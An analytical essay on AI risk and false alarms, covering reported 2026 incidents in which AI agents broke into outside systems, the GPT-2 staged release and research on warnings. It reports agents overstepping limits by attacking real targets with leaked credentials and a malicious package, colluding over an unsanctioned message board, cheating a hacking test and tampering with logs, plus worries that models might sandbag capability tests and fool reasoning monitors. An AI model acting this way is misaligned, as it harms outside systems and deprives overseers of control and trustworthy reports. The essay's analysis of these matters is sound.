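Alexander's test for dangerous AI is whether it can "hack important systems, or help terrorists commit attacks". Several critics thought he had changed the subject. One wrote that everyone agrees AI makes people more capable, including hackers and terrorists, but the dispute is over whether AI will escape human control and destroy humanity. Another commenter observed that cheese kills people every year and nobody calls for a pause in making it.

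The two claims need separate evidence. The hacking half of Alexander's test has been met, 474 years before its deadline. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the AI company Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarized an inquiry by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than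 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's account as reposted in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.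 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

The evidence on terrorism is weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People's attempts to misuse a model do not show how much it could have helped them.

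In 2024, critics who expected minor damage before major damage could still say that none had happened, but they no longer can. The Anthropic cases also show how easily people can miss a warning sign. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

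### Whether safeguards keep up

One commenter argued that the danger from AI depends on how powerful it is relative to the barriers around it. If the barriers grow as fast as the power, AI may never become more dangerous than it is now. Another would be very surprised if a hostile AI could hack important systems in 2500, because other advanced AI would be guarding them. A defender can run the same AI as the attacker and fix every flaw it finds. The reply was that a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in, or a few in a system with several layers of defense.

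Commenters had a similar exchange about model size. One suggested that if many well-behaved models of 10^26 FLOPs have had practice against bad ones, they could probably stop a bad model of 10^27 FLOPs. Someone replied that this assumes the smaller models are trustworthy and all on the same side, when in practice rival companies and warring states would own them.

Anthropic's results partly support each side. The models in its four incidents were running without the safeguards included in released versions, and Anthropic found that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behavior. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it relied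 on the model's written statement that its surroundings were simulated.

### What the break-ins show about losing control

The 2026 cases are much weaker evidence for the claim that AI will escape control and destroy humanity. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they were given, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide their actions. It judged them reckless, and biased in interpreting the evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that it was not in a simulation, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. OpenAI's agents came closer to what the critics had in mind, because they coordinated and tried to tamper with records, but Greenblatt describes that work as an effort to cheat on a test.

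Incidents like these do little to settle the dispute, because people on both sides could have expected them. Those who think AI will escape control would expect early models to overstep their limits, and those who think of AI as an unreliable tool would expect harm when a company tells it to attack something and leaves it connected to the internet.

The incidents are stronger evidence against one argument for calm. A commenter wrote in 2024 that any AI would have to run on a huge server farm, act through human institutions and keep persuading people not to switch it off. Mythos 5 did run on computers that people controlled, but it got onto PyPI with a disposable email address and into the database with leaked credentials, and it didn't need to persuade anyone to leave it running. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world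 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company discovered the first three break-ins when it reviewed the transcripts afterward.

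## What false alarms do to trust in the people who warn

Alexander had written about false alarms before. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 post in the same newsletter, is about experts who watch for something that rarely happens and the rules of thumb they come to rely on.

In one example, a security guard works at a pillow store that nobody wants to rob. He checks every noise, and it is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right that there is no robber 99.9 percent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

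In another story, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, whatever happened the year before. She appoints experts to watch it. The honest ones sometimes think the lava looks odd and say so. The others belong to a cult and secretly consult a rock whose answer is always that the volcano is not erupting. After each false alarm, the queen punishes the expert who raised it and promotes the cultists, who were right. Five hundred years later, only cultists are left. The ground shakes, they check their rock, and the eruption kills everyone.

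Some invented figures show how strong this selection is. Suppose a volcano erupts in 0.1 percent of years, and an honest expert warns in 5 percent of years and never misses an eruption. Then 2 percent of the warnings come true. They are still useful because the estimated risk rises from 0.1 percent to 2 percent when the expert warns, and a year without a warning is safe. But the honest expert is right in 95.1 percent of years, while the cultist, who never warns, is right in 99.9 percent. Over a forty-year career, the cultist has a 96 percent chance of never being wrong.

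Alexander suggests that laziness may lead experts to always predict that nothing will happen, or that they may do so because breaking a well-known rule and failing is more humiliating than missing something everyone else missed too. But false alarms would favor experts who rarely warn even if every expert were sincere, because some people worry less than others.

The rock also makes listeners too confident. Suppose the rule of thumb alone makes the queen 99.9 percent sure there will be no eruption. Several experts then agree, each claiming separate evidence, and she moves to 99.999 percent, which multiplies her odds of no eruption by about a hundred. If the experts were all using the rule she already knew, they would have agreed whether or not an eruption was coming. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should have stayed at 99.9 percent.

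The volcano's risk never rises, so the 2022 post defends a different claim from the 2024 essay. By the test that Alexander later applied to Penny Panic, the queen should keep her estimate at 1 in 1,000 until she gets new evidence. The honest experts' warnings give her some because they come only when the lava changes, whereas the doctor's warnings add none because they come before every dose. A queen could therefore accept all of the 2022 post and still ignore an adviser who warned her every spring that the volcano might erupt that year.

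### What the queen pays for

*Rock is Strong*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts most of the blame on the queen. People noticed that she said she wanted to hear about eruptions but rewarded those who told her there wouldn't be one. Mowshowitz thinks the pillow store is much the same. It probably hired a guard to satisfy the insurance company and deter thieves, and he can do both by being there in uniform, even if he spends his time on a crossword.

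He proposes several fixes. The queen should let other people judge whether a warning was justified when the expert gave it, instead of punishing whoever turns out to be wrong. She should estimate how often the experts ought to raise an alarm, and become suspicious if they go a long time without one. She could split the experts into three departments that never talk to each other, and punish the third if the other two warn and it doesn't. She could also dump something strange-smelling next to the volcano to see who reports it, and give the experts other things to forecast so they stay in practice.

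Planted signs and practice forecasts look the most useful, because they would give the queen results within her lifetime. Scoring the eruption forecasts themselves would take far too long, because a cultist who always says 0 percent would be ahead of the honest expert until the volcano erupted. The expert, who says 2 percent in warning years and 0 in the rest, would do only slightly better in the long run. On the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, the expert would get 0.00098 and the cultist 0.00100, where lower is better.

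A former lifeguard commented on Mowshowitz's post that a lifeguard had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing someone drowning on any one look at the pool, which is much lower than the chance of the volcano erupting. But lifeguards look every 15 to 30 seconds, and the commenter and colleagues rescued a few swimmers each summer. Unlike the queen, a pool manager can find out within a season or two whether the staff are paying attention.

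Mowshowitz also thinks Alexander ignores the downsides of alarms. Alexander describes a family doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in her career and miss three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. Catching the other two would mean examining 80,000 people for each life saved, and would lead to many needless tests and treatments.

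Another character is a weatherman who never predicts a hurricane. His port prospers until a hurricane sinks its ships. Mowshowitz argues that if other forecasters' warnings meant only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, canceling voyages for each of them was a mistake, and the town was right to pay someone who never warned. At 20 percent, the town might have been wrong. He adds that the calculation is very different for a danger that could kill everyone, such as unsafe AI or an engineered plague. That exception covers the AI risk people argue about most, so his defense of the weatherman offers little support for ignoring that risk.

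### The boy's side of the fable

Some employers reward experts for raising alarms. A commenter on the 2024 essay wrote that some bank strategists have made careers out of predicting crashes, because a forecast of disaster gets attention and steady advice to be a little careful does not. Before judging an expert's record, a listener needs to know whether the expert is rewarded for false alarms or for missed warnings.

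Several commenters brought up the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop coming, and then a real wolf arrives. One commenter agreed with Alexander that the villagers are wrong to stay at home, but thought the moral was meant for the boy, because changing your own behavior is easier than changing everyone else's. The commenter suggested that the boy could propose building a fence, and that people worried about AI could say they don't think a model of 10^25 FLOPs is especially dangerous, but testing has to start somewhere and too early is better than too late. Another commenter, responding to this use of the fable in general, said that a real wolf may eat the whole village, so the villagers can't treat it as the boy's problem.

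The fable is a poor match for the doctor, who never claimed to have seen a wolf.

A more serious objection is that most people can't follow Alexander's advice to start with their own estimate of how a danger grows. One commenter answered that most people lack the time and knowledge to work out base rates, so they depend on experts, and the experts are the ones raising false alarms. If those experts prove unreliable, the public can neither understand the danger nor trust anyone who claims to understand it. The commenter thought the remedy was for experts to be trustworthy rather than for everyone to calculate the risk themselves.

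This is right about AI, which has no actuarial table. For most people, the warner's record is a large part of the evidence. But they can judge that record correctly only if they know whether the warner put the chance of disaster at 2 percent or 98 percent, and headlines usually leave that out.

The same commenter quoted one of Alexander's earlier essays against the 2024 one. In *You Are Still Crying Wolf*, written after Donald Trump first won the presidency in 2016, Alexander told Trump's critics to stop calling him an openly white supremacist Nazi. He argued that if a politician who really fit the description came along, nobody would listen, because "we already wasted all those terms this year". The commenter thought the 2024 essay could have included a sentence or two of this advice.

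The two essays are compatible. Trump's critics in 2016 were making a confident claim about what he already was, and Alexander thought the evidence contradicted it. The doctor in the 2024 essay warns of a small chance that something will happen. Still, in 2016 Alexander expected false alarms to wear out the public's attention and held the people who raised them responsible, while in 2024 he mostly blames the listeners.

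Listeners also hold one person's false alarm against other people who give warnings. One commenter groups all predictions of catastrophe together and thinks less of that whole way of reasoning each time one fails. Another has heard that paper would ruin people's memories and that paperbacks, radio, television and video games would ruin the young, so is skeptical that short videos will ruin attention spans. This commenter wonders whether the skepticism is fair, since leaded gasoline did harm children. Someone else replies that after a week of reading only online, it takes them an hour or so to settle back into a printed book.

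Grouping warnings like this makes sense if they share a source, such as a general dislike of new things, but less so if they rest on separate evidence, as with warnings about lead and warnings that novels are bad for teenagers.

A commenter also suggested counting how many people are warning at each point. If more people warn as the danger gets closer, whether through a higher dose, a later date or a greater provocation, they are probably responding to evidence. If the number is unrelated to the danger, the warnings may be rhetoric. By that test, the charge that Alexander says the Republican machine made at every election deserved little weight, while a sudden rise in worry among Biden's allies would have deserved a lot.

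### Tornadoes and icy roads

Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to measure what false alarms do. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After using a statistical model to allow for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary gap between areas).

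The loss of trust appears to be real, and it appears to kill people. The evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in some way that the model did not account for. Simmons and Sutter did not conclude that forecasters should simply warn less. That would mean missing more tornadoes, and they estimated that the weather service could not reduce casualties by trading false alarms for missed tornadoes, or the reverse.

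In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants saw a series of overnight temperature forecasts and decided each time whether to salt a town's roads. They faced a large penalty if they didn't salt and the roads froze. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice.

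A game about road salt is very different from a decision about nuclear war or AI, and the participants got feedback after every round. But the result is still some evidence against the idea that people can win back trust by withholding an occasional warning.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2 is a well-known false alarm in AI, but it was more tentative than a common account, in which OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release and the model turned out to be harmless. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fake social media posts and produce spam. It therefore withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged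 that other researchers could reproduce the work.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and one about half the full size in August. Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a survey gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely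 on alone.

The lack of misuse in those nine months is weak evidence about whether the original worry was right. OpenAI had kept the full model from the public for nearly all of that time, so the precaution may have worked or may have been unnecessary. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat. But the company had not been confident when it raised the worry, so even a clear false alarm should have done little harm to its credibility.

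Staged release is like a version of the drug story in which the doctor runs tests between doses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats it as a model to build on, since it was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The report recommends adding outside audits at each stage. It also suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing theirs.

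### Saving warnings and wording them

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement. A commenter on Alexander's essay recalled him saying in an interview that people have to save their warnings if they want them to keep their force. He makes a slightly different point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he says "it's actually dangerous to cry wolf", because people will look at a model he has called risky and see that it obviously isn't. He thinks imposing heavy burdens on harmless models would antagonize people and make Anthropic lose its place in the conversation.

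Anthropic's answer was a set of if-then commitments. The company tests whether each new model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it can work on its own, including on AI research. If a model exceeds a set level of ability, stricter security and safety rules apply. Anthropic doesn't claim that a model below that level is dangerous, so it isn't a false alarm if the model turns out to be harmless.

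The policy then depends on the tests. Amodei said that the trigger needs a buffer so that Anthropic doesn't miss the danger, and that more capable models might deliberately do badly on the tests. He also said that the company had to keep revising the policy.

Someone replied to the commenter that people should not warn too early, because listeners will wrongly hold it against them, and that listeners should not make that mistake. But withholding warnings makes silence harder to interpret. If the queen's experts keep quiet about a 2 percent risk to protect their reputations, she can no longer assume that a year without warnings is safe.

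Stating a probability avoids some of this loss of trust. One commenter called a warning without a probability basically worthless. Another wanted warners to replace "this thing is coming" with the chance that it will happen, and to add that the chance rises each time someone takes the risk. Many lifelong smokers never get cancer, and a doctor's job is to tell smokers the odds. Someone else wanted the same from people who reassure others. For example, a writer who debunks fears of overpopulation could add that it will be a problem eventually and say roughly when.

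Mowshowitz likewise thinks that experts often can't do much better than a rule of thumb unless they are allowed to answer in probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment supports this, since participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

A warning that gives a probability also needs to give reasons for it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece on the website of the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) mocks Anthropic's Evan Hubinger for giving a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years or so. Jones complains that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking for evidence. He thinks the warnings are really advertisements for AI's power, and that they leave the public unsure what to believe and suspicious of everything the companies claim.

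Jones is right to ask for evidence, and a company that profits from seeming powerful is not in the doctor's position. But his list of failed predictions mixes warnings with boasts, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years. He also says that none of the earlier alarms, including those about losing control, has come true, though AI agents broke into Hugging Face that same year. The advertising theory is a poor fit for Jacob Coxon, whom Jones also criticizes, because Coxon left his job at Anthropic over the danger.

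Ten quiet years would not do much to refute Hubinger either. A listener who started out evenly split between his estimate of 10 percent and a critic's estimate of zero should still think there is a 47 percent chance that Hubinger's is right. Nobody could live to see a forecast of extinction come true, so the public has to judge such forecasters on their smaller predictions. Amodei made one about a year before the interview, when he told the Senate that AI might pose serious biological risks within two to three years. That period is over or nearly over, and we can't tell from the misuse attempts Anthropic has reported whether he was right.
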